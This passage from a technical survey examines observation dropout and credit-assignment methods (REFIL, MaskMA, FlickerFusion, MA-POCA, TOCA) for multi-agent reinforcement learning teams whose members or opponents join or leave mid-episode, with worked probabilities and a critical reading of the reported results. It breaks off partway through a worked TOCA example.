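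It would be a harder test if a carrier left while the table was in the air. Four evenly spaced carriers stand 90 degrees apart, and if one leaves, the other three need to move to 120 degrees apart. The attention network drops the missing teammate from its input at once, but the remaining agents have never practised changing position while holding a table.

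## Hiding entities from the observation, in training and at test time

A network that accepts any number of entities may still respond badly to a number that didn't occur in training. *Observation dropout* hides some entities from each agent without changing the network. If there are six pursuers and the team trained with at most four, it hides two from each agent so that the input resembles the training input. The hidden pursuers can still catch someone, so the method works only if agents can do without the missing information or recover it later.

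The idea comes from ordinary *dropout*, which Srivastava and colleagues described in 2014. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero during training so that later layers cannot rely on any one of them. After training, the full network normally makes the predictions. Observation dropout removes whole entities instead. In Tag, it deletes all six numbers that describe a pursuer, because deleting only some could leave a velocity without a position. Some versions keep hiding entities after training.

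### Random groups in REFIL

Iqbal and colleagues hide entities only during training. Their method, REFIL, relies on agents often being able to ignore most of what is around them. In their example, a footballer has broken through the defence and has only the goalkeeper to beat. This situation is much the same in five-a-side and eleven-a-side football, so a network that learns to ignore the other players can apply what it learned in one game to the other.

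REFIL randomly splits the entities into two groups and keeps the split for the whole training episode. It draws a probability between 0 and 1, then places each entity in the first group with that probability, so the groups can be very uneven. With eight entities, an agent shares its group with all seven others in 22% of episodes and is alone in 3%.

Suppose agent 1 and pursuer A form one group, and agent 2 and pursuer B the other. Agent 1 scores its actions from everything it can observe, as in ordinary QMIX. It also scores them from its own group, which contains pursuer A, and again from the other group, which contains agent 2 and pursuer B. A mixing network combines the group-based scores of all the agents into an additional estimate of the team's value. Training pushes this estimate and the ordinary one towards the same target, which comes from the full observations. The total loss is

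$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_Q + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_Q$ is the ordinary QMIX loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the loss for the group-based estimate, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

With $\lambda = 0$, REFIL is QMIX with attention. With $\lambda = 1$, the network trains only on the groups, and in StarCraft it learned nothing useful. Iqbal and colleagues think this is because the agents still act on full observations and the training targets still depend on them, so the network also has to learn to handle full observations. A dropout scheme should therefore train the network on the same kind of observation it will act on.

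Iqbal and colleagues also tested whether the groups should be random. They built a game in which eight agents move around a ring of six cells and try to gather with others of their colour. Each agent can safely ignore the other colour, so the ideal split is known. Splitting by colour barely improved on QMIX with attention, but fully random splits did better, and random splits within each colour did best. This is probably because small situations, such as two teammates in neighbouring cells, recur across many episodes, and random splits let the network learn about them in isolation.

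In StarCraft battles with three to eight units on each side, REFIL won more often than every method it was compared with, but no units arrived during these battles. After training, REFIL agents receive everything they can observe, so the network still receives all six pursuers. The training may make the extra pursuers less distracting, but their number is still outside the training range.

### Random masks in MaskMA

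*MaskMA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses masking to prepare agents for limited sight. Its network learns by imitating recorded games of expert StarCraft teams. During training it receives the last ten states of every unit on the map, but during a real battle each agent can use only information about units within its sight range.

To close this gap, MaskMA blocks randomly chosen connections in the attention network during training. If it blocks the connection from unit 1 to unit 5, the network must choose unit 1's action without directly using unit 5's state. The share of connections blocked varies randomly from none to all. At test time the random masking stops, and each agent's mask blocks only the units that agent cannot see.

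Liu and colleagues compared several ways of masking on the 11 maps they used for training:

| Masking in training | Win rate with full sight | Win rate with limited sight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 42% |
| 20% of connections | 90% | 58% |
| 50% of connections | 88% | 72% |
| 80% of connections | 83% | 82% |
| Each agent's real sight range | 56% | 84% |
| A random share, from 0% to 100% | 91% | 89% |

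The random share did better than even the agents' real sight ranges, which exactly match those used in the test. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents gather more units into view as a battle develops, so they need practice with many different numbers of visible units. The result is a good argument for varying how much a dropout scheme hides, although it comes from familiar maps and not from tests with unit counts outside the training range.

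On 60 maps not used in training, MaskMA won 78% of battles, compared with 44% for MADT, an earlier imitation method. These battles started with new combinations of units, but one training map had 66 units, so a large test battle was not necessarily larger than those in training. MaskMA also uses other units' descriptions to score actions that target them, so the improvement is not due to masking alone.

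Liu and colleagues also tested real mid-episode changes. In one test, an eighth marine joined a team of seven fighting nine enemies. In another, one marine in a team of eight stopped moving.

| When the change happened | Win rate when a marine joined | Win rate when a marine stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 87% |
| One fifth of the way through | 80% | 2% |
| Two fifths | 78% | 38% |
| Three fifths | 50% | 71% |
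| Four fifths | 11% | 87% |

MaskMA had trained on battles of eight marines against nine, so the arrival brought the team to its training size. When the marine arrived early, the win rate was close to the 87% of a team that had eight marines from the start. The new marine clearly contributed, and the policy still worked after it appeared. But the win rates mostly track how long the team had eight working marines, and Liu and colleagues did not run these tests on a policy trained without masking, so the benefit of masking for mid-episode changes is unknown.

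### FlickerFusion's two procedures

In FlickerFusion, Koh and colleagues hide entities both in training and at test time. The name refers to the way a light that flickers fast enough looks steady. Training goes as follows:

1. At the start of each episode, draw the number of entities of each type, from one up to the training maximum, and create the game.
2. At every step, draw how many entities of each type to hide, from zero up to the number drawn for the episode.
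3. For each agent separately, choose that many entities at random and remove them from its observation.
4. Store the reduced observations in the *replay buffer*, a collection of past experience.
5. At regular intervals, draw a batch from the buffer and update the networks with QMIX.

REFIL failed at $\lambda = 1$, where its agents had to act on full observations that their group-based training did not cover. FlickerFusion also trains on reduced observations throughout, but its agents act on the same kind of observation they learn from. They occasionally get the full observation too, since the number of hidden entities is sometimes zero.

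At test time, each agent goes through these steps at every moment of the game, without communicating with its teammates:

1. If the agent has just entered, start it with an empty history.
2. Count the entities of each type that it observes and subtract the training maximum for that type.
3. Hide that many entities of the type, chosen at random. If the result is zero or negative, hide none.
4. Add the reduced observation to the agent's history.
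5. Score the available actions from that history and take the best.
6. Add the actions of the agents that remain in view to the history.

The number to hide is

$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \max\left(0,\; n_\ell(t) - N_{\ell,\,\text{train}}^{\max}\right)$$

where $n_\ell(t)$ is the number of entities of type $\ell$ present at step $t$. Koh and colleagues call this *domain-aware* dropout because the number hidden depends on the training range. In Tag it cuts an observation of 71 or 77 numbers back to the 53 that a plain network has trained weights for. In an attention network, it masks the extra entities.

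Under the formula, each agent hides one fewer entity when an entity leaves, so if six pursuers fall to five, each agent hides one instead of two. The formula doesn't help when the number of entities falls below the training minimum, because hiding entities would only make the observation smaller. Training may help in that case, since the agents have practised with much of the scene missing.

It is unclear from FlickerFusion's pseudocode whether an agent can hide itself from its own observation. Implementers should rule this out, because an agent without its own position cannot work out which way to run.

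Training also rarely shows the network a full set of entities. Four pursuers are visible in only 5% of training steps, because a quarter of episodes contain four and a fifth of the steps in those episodes hide none of them. None or one is visible in 64% of steps. In an out-of-range test, exactly four are visible at every step. That input is within the training range, but the network has rarely been trained on it. Designers can correct this by hiding few or no entities more often in training.

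### When a sixth pursuer arrives

Suppose five agents face five pursuers, the training maximum for each type is four, and a sixth pursuer enters. Each agent hides one pursuer before the arrival and two afterwards. The network receives four pursuers in both cases, so the arrival does not change the size of its input.

At any step after the arrival, an agent misses a particular pursuer with probability

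$$\frac{2}{6} = \frac{1}{3}$$

Because the agent draws again at every step, it misses the same pursuer three steps in a row with probability $(1/3)^3 = 1/27$, or about 4%. The agents also draw independently, so all five miss that pursuer at the same step with probability $(1/3)^5 = 1/243$.

Over 100 remaining steps, an agent still loses sight of a given pursuer for three or more consecutive steps about 2.4 times on average. The chance that an agent has observed all six pursuers at least once is 40% after two steps, 78% after three and 98% after five.

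A newcomer is as likely to be hidden as any other entity. Each agent has a one-in-three chance of missing it when it enters, and there is only a 13% chance that all five agents observe it immediately. The delay is usually a step or two, which matters more if pursuers can enter right beside an agent.

### How memory could combine partial views

Koh and colleagues argue that the changing views add up to a nearly full view over time. In their networks, the recurrent memory that could combine the views holds 64 to 512 numbers, depending on the game.

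Suppose a pursuer is at (1.0, 0.5) and moving left by 0.1 per step when it drops out of an agent's view. Two steps later, a network that has kept this information can estimate that the pursuer is near (0.8, 0.5). Training encourages such estimates because a pursuer that the agent cannot observe can still run into it and reduce the team's reward. But the estimate gets worse with time because pursuers in Tag turn towards whichever agent is nearest.

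The network also has to match entities between steps. Observations in Tag contain no identity numbers for pursuers, so a pursuer that appears at (0.8, 0.5) might be the one seen earlier or a different one. Matching is harder for plain networks because FlickerFusion joins the remaining entities into one list. Hiding the second pursuer can move the third into its place, so a pursuer's place in the list may change between steps.

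The argument has a deeper problem, because the input is back within the training range but the memory may not be. If the memory combines the views into a picture of all six pursuers, it contains more pursuers than it ever did in training. If it tracks only four, it stays in range but leaves two pursuers out. Koh and colleagues offer the combined view as an intuition, and it is not clear which of these happens.

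FlickerFusion could also work without much help from memory. An agent that steers away from four randomly chosen pursuers at each step will tend, over several steps, to steer away from all six, because its momentum averages out the individual choices. The network would then never need information about all six at once.

A tester can measure how much memory contributes by running the trained team with the agents' memories cleared at every step. This also removes other useful information, so the tester should repeat the comparison with four pursuers, where nothing is hidden, and check whether performance drops more with six.

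### What Proposition 3.1 guarantees

Random choices could leave one pursuer hidden from almost everyone while every agent observes another. Koh and colleagues prove a limit on how uneven the choices are on average. Let $N_A$ be the number of agents, $N_\ell$ the number of entities of type $\ell$, and $\Delta_\ell$ the number that each agent hides. Let $s_i$ be the share of agents that hide entity $i$, and let $p = \Delta_\ell/N_\ell$ be what that share would be if the team spread its choices perfectly evenly. Proposition 3.1 then states that

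$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i |s_i - p|\Big] \leq \sqrt{\frac{\Delta_\ell\,(N_\ell-\Delta_\ell)}{N_A}}$$

The sum measures the total unevenness.

The proof uses the fact that each agent hides entity $i$ with probability $p$, independently of the others, so the number of the $N_A$ agents that hide it follows a binomial distribution. The average distance of this number from its mean is at most its standard deviation, and summing the standard deviations over all entities gives the bound.

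With five agents that each hide two of six pursuers, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 4}{5}} \approx 1.26$$

If all five agents hid the same two pursuers, the share would be 1 for those two and 0 for the other four. The unevenness would be $2 \times \frac{2}{3} + 4 \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 2.67$, more than twice the bound. If the agents choose independently, the exact average is about 1.05, so the bound is reasonably tight here.

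Koh and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the hidden sets overlap as little as possible. Two agents that choose independently have a 60% chance of hiding at least one pursuer in common. A planned assignment that hid four of the pursuers from two agents each and the other two from one agent each would reduce the unevenness to 0.53.

The guarantee is also weaker for small teams. The bound rises to 2 with two agents and to 2.83 with one. A single agent's unevenness is always 2.67, which is already below the bound, so the proposition rules out nothing in that case.

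More importantly, the bound concerns how the team as a whole divides its attention at a single step. The agents cannot share what they observe, so if agent 1 has hidden the pursuer right behind it, it doesn't benefit from agents 2 and 3 observing that pursuer unless they act on what they see. The proposition treats a pursuer about to make contact the same as one on the far side of the square. It also holds if each agent picks two pursuers once and hides them for the rest of the game, so it gives no reason to redraw which pursuers are hidden.

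### How many entities to hide

Hiding fewer entities than the excess over the training range leaves the input out of range, and hiding more discards information. Koh and colleagues also tried hiding a random number of entities at each step, regardless of the training range, but this scored lower in most of their tests. With six pursuers, this version hides between zero and six, leaving five or six visible in 29% of steps and none in 14%.

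Hiding even the right number of entities removes information that may matter. If two of six pursuers are hidden, the network receives the same number of pursuers as it would with a team of four. If six pursuers need a different formation, such as a tighter one, the agents have little to indicate that they should use it. Designers could supply the true count as a separate input, but a count of six would itself be outside the training range.

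The cost of hiding the exact excess also rises quickly as more pursuers arrive. With a training maximum of four:

| Pursuers present | Hidden from each agent | Chance of missing a given pursuer at one step | Chance of missing it for three steps | Steps needed for a 95% chance of observing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 1% | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | 4% | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 50% | 13% | 5 |
| 12 | 8 | 67% | 30% | 8 |
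| 24 | 20 | 83% | 58% | 17 |

A memory of a few steps is enough with six pursuers, but with 24 an agent has to remember each pursuer's position for much longer, and the pursuer may have changed direction several times since it was last seen. A fixed window like MaskMA's ten steps would often be too short, since 16% of the time an agent would not see a given pursuer at any point in the window. Liu and colleagues found that longer windows improved their results, even though their agents lost sight of units only because of their limited sight range. For a large excess over the training range, designers should widen that range if they can.

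### Which ones to hide

Choosing at random which entities to hide is simple and needs no knowledge of the task, but it is as likely to hide the nearest pursuer as any other. With six pursuers, the nearest one is hidden a third of the time. If it is three steps from contact, there is a 1 in 27 chance that the agent does not observe it again before the collision. Memory may still help the agent avoid the collision, but only if the agent had observed the pursuer before.

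Hiding teammates and targets causes other problems. In Spread, an agent sitting on a target may leave when that target is hidden. If there are five agents but training had at most four, each agent's observation omits one teammate, assuming that agents never hide themselves. When two agents are heading for the same target, there is then a 1 in 16 chance at each step that neither observes the other.

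Always showing the nearest entities avoids the sudden loss of a close pursuer, but never shows distant ones. A compromise is to keep the nearest pursuer in view and hide two of the other five at random. Each of those five is then hidden 40% of the time, compared with 33% under purely random hiding. The same rule should apply in training, because a network trained with purely random hiding has learned that an unseen pursuer may be right beside it, so it may be overly cautious.

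When dropout hides a pursuer from the policy, the robot's sensors still detect it. Designers can therefore add a simple emergency rule outside the network that uses the full observation, for example to block any move that would cause an immediate collision. The rule should also be active in training, so that the policy learns what its moves lead to with the rule in place.

### How often to redraw

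Koh and colleagues redraw each agent's hidden pursuers at every step for two reasons. An agent that kept the same pursuers hidden would never observe them, and a new draw takes any arrival into account immediately.

Constantly redrawing which entities are hidden can make an agent indecisive. Suppose one pursuer is close on the left, another is equally close on the right, and four more are further away. Exactly one of the two close pursuers is visible in 53% of steps. In those steps, the agent may move away from whichever one it sees, and so go back and forth between them while both approach. An agent with a good memory avoids this because it still accounts for the hidden pursuer. An agent without one would do better to escape upwards or downwards, but it learns to do so only if the situation comes up often enough in training.

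If the agent redrew the set of hidden entities only every five steps, movement would be steadier, but a hidden pursuer would stay out of view for at least five steps. When the agent redraws at every step, the chance of a pursuer being hidden five times in a row is only 1 in 243. How long the team can tolerate losing sight of a pursuer depends on how far the pursuer can travel while hidden.

An agent can also hide entities in a fixed rotation. With six pursuers in three pairs, it hides one pair at each step and starts again after the third, so no pursuer is out of view for two steps in a row. Different agents can start with different pairs so that they don't all hide the same pursuers at once. The software would need to keep the pursuers in a consistent order and regroup them when one enters or leaves, and the team should train with the same rotation. Koh and colleagues tested only random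 choices, so it is unknown whether the shorter gaps would improve the team's return.

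## How much observation dropout helps

Koh and colleagues compared FlickerFusion with 11 other methods on all 12 MPEv2 tests. For each method and test, they trained five copies for 3 million steps each (15,000 episodes of Tag or 30,000 of the shorter Spread). They chose the seeds at random, set the length of training in advance and changed neither afterwards, so they could not pick seeds or stopping points that gave better results. Every method had the same budget for tuning its settings.

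The FlickerFusion paper adds dropout to two backbones, QMIX with a plain network and QMIX with attention. It reports that FlickerFusion had the highest average return in 10 of the 12 tests, and that dropout improved on the backbone in 22 of 24 comparisons. It also reports that FlickerFusion had the lowest median spread across seeds and was the only method to reduce the spread relative to its backbone. All the tests start outside the training range and then add entities, so the results measure how well dropout handles both at once.

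### Returns with and without dropout

These are the average returns in three of the six games, with the standard deviation across the five copies:

| Test | Plain | Plain with dropout | Attention | Attention with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, agents enter | −209.1 ± 27.4 | −183.7 ± 29.4 | −190.1 ± 8.6 | −198.4 ± 17.0 |
| Spread, targets enter | −242.8 ± 37.3 | −209.0 ± 25.4 | −251.5 ± 42.0 | −230.1 ± 18.6 |
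| Repel, agents enter | 380.0 ± 195.0 | 906.1 ± 42.3 | 719.0 ± 141.7 | 845.6 ± 99.1 |
| Repel, pursuers enter | 883.7 ± 225.6 | 1,189.0 ± 48.6 | 927.4 ± 215.1 | 1,070.2 ± 215.4 |
| Tag, agents enter | −41.6 ± 16.5 | −18.8 ± 24.3 | −14.4 ± 9.8 | −2.1 ± 0.8 |
| Tag, pursuers enter | −62.5 ± 36.4 | −33.7 ± 15.9 | −26.6 ± 10.9 | −9.4 ± 3.8 |

Raw returns can be compared within a row because every method in it was run on the same test. Dropout raised the average return in 11 of these 12 comparisons. The exception was attention in Spread when agents enter, where the average fell by 8.3 points and the variation across the five seeds doubled. With so few seeds, a difference that small could easily be chance, so dropout may have had no effect there.

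The improvement in Tag is large. Each collision carries a 2-point penalty, so if the agents stay inside the square, dropout cuts an attention team's collisions from about seven per episode to one when agents enter, and from about 13 to five when pursuers enter. In Repel, the plain network's gain when agents enter is equivalent to keeping each pursuer at an average distance of 1.2 instead of 0.5, although part of the gain may come from agents straying outside less often.

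The teams in Spread still play badly, even with dropout. When agents enter, the average distance from a target to its nearest agent is about 0.42 for the plain team and 0.37 for the team with dropout, in a square 2 wide. Five agents placed at random would average about 0.5 between centres, and less as the reward measures it, because the reward subtracts both radii. Both teams may therefore be little better than random placement, and a randomly moving team would be a useful comparison.

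FlickerFusion's claimed first place in 10 tests uses the better of its two versions in each test. The plain version came first in eight tests and the attention version in two, both in Tag. In those two tests, the plain network with dropout did worse than the attention network without it. Designers don't know in advance which backbone will suit a new task, so they should try both.

### Whether the gains could be chance

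With only five copies per method, most of the differences are uncertain. Four of the 12 differences in the table are significant at the 5% level in a t-test that allows for unequal spreads. These are the plain network's gains in both Repel tests and the attention network's gains in both Tag tests, although the Tag result with new agents is barely significant.

The consistency across tests is stronger evidence. Dropout improved results in 22 of 24 comparisons, which would be extremely unlikely if it had no effect and the comparisons were independent. They are not fully independent, because both tests of a game use the same training conditions. But dropout improved both tests in 10 of the 12 combinations of game and backbone, which would happen by chance at most about 2% of the time. Dropout probably helps in these games on average, but its benefit in any one of them is much less certain.

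Koh and colleagues also calculated interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst copies. They describe these as consistent with the main results, but several comparisons reverse, including Spread with the plain network and Tag when pursuers enter. In those cases, the advantage in the ordinary average depends on the extreme copies. A method that prevents the occasional disastrous copy is still useful to someone who trains only one, but less useful to someone who trains ten and deploys the best.

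### Whether results become more predictable

The evidence that dropout reduces the spread across seeds is mixed. The spread falls in eight of the comparisons in the table and rises in four, though one of those rises is only from 215.1 to 215.4. The typical spread with dropout is a little over half the backbone's.

With five seeds, a change must be about threefold to show a real difference. Only three of the reductions are that large: those for the plain network in both Repel tests and for attention in Tag when agents enter. The doubling in Spread is also too small, so it is weak evidence that dropout makes training less reliable there.

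Across all 12 tests, FlickerFusion's median standard deviation is about 22 with attention and 25 with the plain network, compared with about 29 for REFIL. FlickerFusion's results vary less, but not by much. Because reward scales differ between games, it would be fairer to divide each method's standard deviation by the backbone's in the same test.

Koh and colleagues also found that methods with higher average returns tended to have smaller spreads, and concluded that designers need not give up reward to gain reliability. But occasional collapses would produce the same pattern, so the pattern does not mean that raising the average return of an already reliable method will make it more reliable.

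### How the other methods did

REFIL is the most useful comparison because it hides entities only during training. FlickerFusion with attention had a higher average return than REFIL in all 12 tests. Of the three games in the table, REFIL improved on QMIX with attention only in Tag, where it scored −9.3 with new agents and −15.2 with new pursuers. It did worse in Spread and Repel. Hiding entities only during training therefore seems less dependable, although the two methods also hide them in different ways.

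CAMA and ODIS, both from 2023, were designed for team compositions not seen in training, but neither did well overall. CAMA was competitive in Repel and came second in Adversary when opponents entered. In Guard, however, it scored around −5,000 when agents entered, compared with about −1,130 for the best version of FlickerFusion. ODIS first learns general skills from recorded games, which took an extra million steps to collect, but it still averaged below −1,700 in both Tag tests. ACORM, a 2024 method that encourages agents to take on different roles, was close to FlickerFusion in Adversary but far behind in Tag.

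Four other baselines from Koh and colleagues each add a *meta-learning* method (MLDG, SMLDG, DG-MAML or Meta DotProd) to QMIX with attention. Meta-learning here means adjusting a network so that what it learns in some training conditions also helps in others. All four did worse than QMIX with attention alone in every test in Spread, Repel and Tag, which is not very surprising because the methods came from outside multi-agent learning.

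Meta DotProd won both Adversary tests, with returns of 82.3 and 34.4, against 60.9 and 9.9 for the better version of FlickerFusion. Koh and colleagues dismiss this result as practically meaningless because Meta DotProd's returns varied so much elsewhere, with spreads across seeds above 7,000 in Tag. That is a reasonable argument against making it the default method, but it is still worth testing on tasks that resemble Adversary, with decoys and opponents that agents must lure away.

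### Other differences between the versions

Koh and colleagues don't make clear whether they trained the baselines only on random compositions or also hid entities from them. They explain that FlickerFusion trains on random compositions and partial observations, then write that they apply "this training procedure" to all the baselines.

The gains reflect dropout in both training and testing if the baselines trained only on random compositions, but dropout at test time alone if the baselines also trained with hidden entities. The second case would put the baselines at a disadvantage, because they would learn from partial observations and have to act on full ones. FlickerFusion took longer to train than the backbones, which is a hint that the training procedures differed, but test episodes or network size could also explain the extra time. The code is public, so anyone who repeats the experiment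 can check how the baselines were trained.

Training each backbone with and without dropout, then testing each copy both ways, would separate dropout's effect during training from its effect at test time. If a copy trained with dropout performs equally well without it at test time, designers could turn dropout off after training and avoid the risk of hiding a dangerous pursuer from an agent that could have observed it.

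The versions with and without dropout also had different amounts of recurrent memory in seven of the 12 combinations of game and backbone, and the version with dropout usually had more. In Repel, the attention network's memory held 512 numbers with dropout and 64 without. In Guard, the plain network's memory held 256 with dropout and 64 without. Koh and colleagues report finding no meaningful relationship between network size and performance while tuning.

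Differences in memory size cannot explain all the gains from dropout. Memory size was the same with and without dropout for the plain network in Spread, Repel and Tag, and for attention in Spread and Tag. Dropout improved the average in nine of those 10 comparisons, including the four that pass the t-test. In the other games, a larger memory might have helped the agents combine partial views, so designers should give both versions the same choice of sizes.

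Designers should also tune on different tests from those used in the final comparison. The best settings varied from game to game, and if designers choose them by their returns in an out-of-range test, the final score on that test will overstate how well the policy handles unanticipated changes.

### Hiding a random number of entities

To find out how much it matters to hide exactly the excess over the training range, Koh and colleagues also hid a random number at test time, from none to all. Training stayed the same. These are the average returns in half of the tests:

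| Test | Plain, excess hidden | Plain, random number hidden | Attention, excess hidden | Attention, random number hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, agents enter | −183.7 | −196.0 | −198.4 | −212.5 |
| Repel, agents enter | 906.1 | 577.8 | 845.6 | 854.1 |
| Repel, pursuers enter | 1,189.0 | 1,046.0 | 1,070.2 | 1,114.9 |
| Tag, agents enter | −18.8 | −204.9 | −2.1 | −6.0 |
| Tag, pursuers enter | −33.7 | −427.9 | −9.4 | −21.2 |
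| Guard, agents enter | −1,127.2 | −1,447.6 | −1,258.3 | −1,410.3 |

With the plain network, hiding the exact excess was better in all 12 tests. With attention, it was better in eight and slightly worse in four, two of them in Repel. Koh and colleagues attribute the difference to the attention network's structure, which depends less on receiving a familiar number of entities.

With attention, hiding a random number did better than hiding nothing in five of the six Spread, Repel and Tag tests. When agents entered in Tag, the return was −14.4 with nothing hidden, −6.0 with a random number hidden and −2.1 with the exact excess hidden, so about two thirds of the gain there did not depend on matching the training range. One possible reason is that agents trained on constantly changing partial views do better when the views keep changing at test time.

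The plain network's collapse to −204.9 in Tag is harder to explain, because weights that training never set cannot be the whole cause. The network uses those weights only when more than eight entities are visible. If six agents and five pursuers are present and the software draws the number to hide separately for each type, that happens in one step out of seven. Plain QMIX without dropout receives more than eight entities at every step of the test, yet it scored far better, at −41.6.

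Sudden changes in the number of entities in the input may be worse than a constant excess. An observation with too many entities could put unfamiliar values into the agent's memory and affect its choices for the next several steps. Plain QMIX also receives too many entities, but their number changes only when one enters.

A single bad copy could also be responsible. If four copies scored −18.8 and the fifth about −950, the average would be −204.9. An agent far outside the square loses 25 points per step, so it could lose that much in 38 steps. The published averages for this comparison don't include the spread across seeds, which would help distinguish one failed copy from a general decline. Until someone looks at the individual copies, −204.9 is a poor estimate of how much the random version usually lowers the score, though it is still a good reason to hide the exact excess when using a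 plain network.

### Whether agents take on different roles

Koh and colleagues suggest that dropout also makes agents behave less alike. They compared agents' attention weights halfway through episodes and found that the weights differed more from agent to agent when FlickerFusion was used. If two agents in Spread attend to different targets, they may be less likely to travel to the same one.

But hiding different entities from different agents automatically changes their attention weights. A hidden entity gets a weight of zero, so two agents running the same network would show different attention patterns even if dropout did nothing for their coordination. The agents' behavior would be better evidence. In Spread, a tester could count how often two agents crowd the same target while another target is uncovered, with and without dropout.

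### Training time

Dropout adds little to training time. On a machine with an RTX 3090 graphics card and 15 processor cores, training the plain network for 3 million steps took 77 minutes without dropout and 81 with it, an increase of 4.1%. For the network with attention, dropout increased the time by 9.1%, from 93 to 101 minutes. The plain network also needs less memory, because it no longer requires weights for the extra entities.

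At that speed, training 29 copies of the plain network with dropout would take about 39 hours. That many copies gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if one copy in ten fails. A designer who has settled on FlickerFusion can therefore use one machine over a weekend to estimate its reliability much better than five seeds allow.

### Missing comparisons

Koh and colleagues varied how many entities to hide, but did not compare redrawing the hidden entities at every step with keeping the same ones hidden until an entity enters or leaves, so the benefit of changing views is untested. A tester could start with the existing trained copies, then train a version with fixed choices in case the existing copies have adapted to constant redrawing.

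There is also no comparison between random selection and the simplest alternative, keeping the nearest entities of each type in view. That alternative would probably suit Tag better than Spread.

The results also cover only added agents or obstacles, and only tests where their numbers fall outside the training range. Within that range, FlickerFusion drops no observations, but its network has mostly trained on partial observations, so it might do worse there than ordinary QMIX. A team that stays within the range 95% of the time could lose more during that time than it gains in the remaining 5%.

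Finally, the published figures do not separate out variation between episodes. Dropout could increase this variation through unlucky draws, even as it raises the average. A tester can check by running one copy of the policy several hundred times with the same starting position and arrivals, changing only which entities dropout hides.

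## Training with agents that leave and join

Koh and colleagues tested observation dropout only on arrivals, and hiding entities cannot teach a team to make up for a lost member. Designers can prepare a team for both arrivals and departures by letting agents join and leave during training. This is easy to simulate, but learning is difficult because the team's reward may come after the agent that earned it has left.

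### Rewards that arrive after an agent has left

Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called Dungeon Escape around the problem of agents leaving during an episode. Five agents share a room with a green dragon that holds the key to the exit. An agent that runs into the dragon kills it, and both disappear from the game. If a teammate then picks up the key and reaches the exit, the whole team earns 1 point. Two other dragons hunt the nearest agent, and the team fails if the green dragon reaches a portal.

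The agent that kills the dragon leaves the episode before the team receives its reward. If it learns only from rewards it receives while present, it won't learn that attacking the dragon is useful. Cohen and colleagues call this the *posthumous credit assignment* problem. They trained agents with PPO, a general-purpose method in which each agent learns from its own experience. These agents learned to use the key when they found it, but they escaped only about half the time, when one of them hit the green dragon by accident. Their reward then fell during training, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the dragon.

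The usual solution is an *absorbing state*, a placeholder that a departed agent occupies until the episode ends. In the StarCraft battles, for example, dead units can choose only "no-op". A departed agent formally stays in the game, so later rewards still count towards its return.

Placeholders waste resources because the software has to store and process them. If six of eight agents leave early, three quarters of the later records describe agents that no longer do anything. A plain critic also needs a reserved input for every agent that might be present.

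Placeholders also slow down learning. Cohen and colleagues trained small networks to average between two and ten numbers, each from 0.25 to 0.75, with zeros as placeholders for unused inputs. A plain network took longer to learn as the maximum number of placeholders increased. An attention network that received only the numbers to be averaged learned faster. When the placeholder was 0.4, the plain network could not solve the task, because 0.4 could also be one of the numbers to be averaged.

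### How MA-POCA replaces the placeholders

Cohen and colleagues' method, MA-POCA, gives the critic only the agents that are still active. The critic encodes each agent's observation, combines the results with attention, and estimates the team's future reward. In its simplest form, the training target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, V(\text{observations of the agents active at } t+1)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that follows the step and $\gamma$ is the discount. The group of agents at $t+1$ can be smaller or larger than the group at $t$. An agent that leaves at step $t$ therefore learns from what its surviving teammates can still achieve. The full method blends targets that look different numbers of steps ahead.

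A separate network estimates a *baseline* for each agent from all the observations and its teammates' actions, but not its own. The target minus the baseline is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the action turned out than the agent's usual behaviour.

Suppose agents A and B are in the dungeon, and A disappears after killing the dragon. The reward at that step is 0, but the critic assigns a value of 0.9 to B's new position, alone beside the key. With a discount of 0.99, A's target is 0.89. If its baseline is 0.5, the advantage is +0.39, and training makes the attack more likely. If A learned only from its own rewards, the target would be 0 and the advantage −0.5, so training would make the attack less likely.

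Cohen and colleagues compared MA-POCA with a version of COMA, an earlier method with a central critic and the same kind of baseline. Their version used a plain network with zeros as placeholders. They ran each method with 10 seeds. They used Dungeon Escape and Baton Pass, a game where an agent collects an orb and presses a button that creates another orb and a new agent to collect it. MA-POCA learned much faster in both games and varied less between seeds, but COMA eventually found the optimal policy too. MA-POCA also learned slightly faster in two games where no agents joined or left, so the placeholders probably don't explain all of its speed advantage.

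These games avoid the problem of a growing observation. The agents in Dungeon Escape use 15 rays to detect the nearest object in each direction, so their input has the same length however many agents are present. In Tag, the agents' networks would still need to handle extra entities, because MA-POCA changes only the critic.

In *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025) distinguish permanent turnover from temporary absence, which leaves a gap in an agent's record. For example, a firefighter may spray a fire, leave to refill, and return after its teammates have put the fire out. The learning algorithm must then estimate how much the earlier spraying helped.

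Saleh Abadi and Soh trained two standard methods on a wildfire game with and without changes in agents, fires and equipment. They report unstable training and much worse performance with the changes, and attribute both to misassigned credit. Misassigned credit may be the cause, but the changes also make the game harder, which could lower performance even if credit were assigned perfectly.

### Separating the effect of turnover from the effect of actions

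Turnover can mislead the agents that remain. If a slow robot replaces a fast one, the team's reward may drop even though the other robots did nothing wrong. *Turnover-orthogonal credit assignment* (TOCA), which Thakur and Singhal introduced in 2026, tries to exclude this drop from the credit assigned to the remaining agents.

During training, the critic receives an *event token*, a short list of numbers that records who left, who joined, and details such as a replacement's capability. It then splits the estimated return into four parts:

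$$Q = \mu + q_A + q_E + q_{AE}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average value given the history, $q_A$ is the effect of the team's joint action, and $q_E$ is the effect of the turnover event. The interaction term $q_{AE}$ measures whether an action is especially good or bad when a particular event occurs.

As an example with invented numbers, consider an agent that can stay at its own landmark or move to cover for a teammate. A weaker agent may replace the teammate at the same step. The team's expected returns are:

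| Agent's action | No replacement | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 2 |
| Cover | 8 | 6 |

If both actions and both events are equally likely, TOCA calculates the credit for covering during a replacement as follows:

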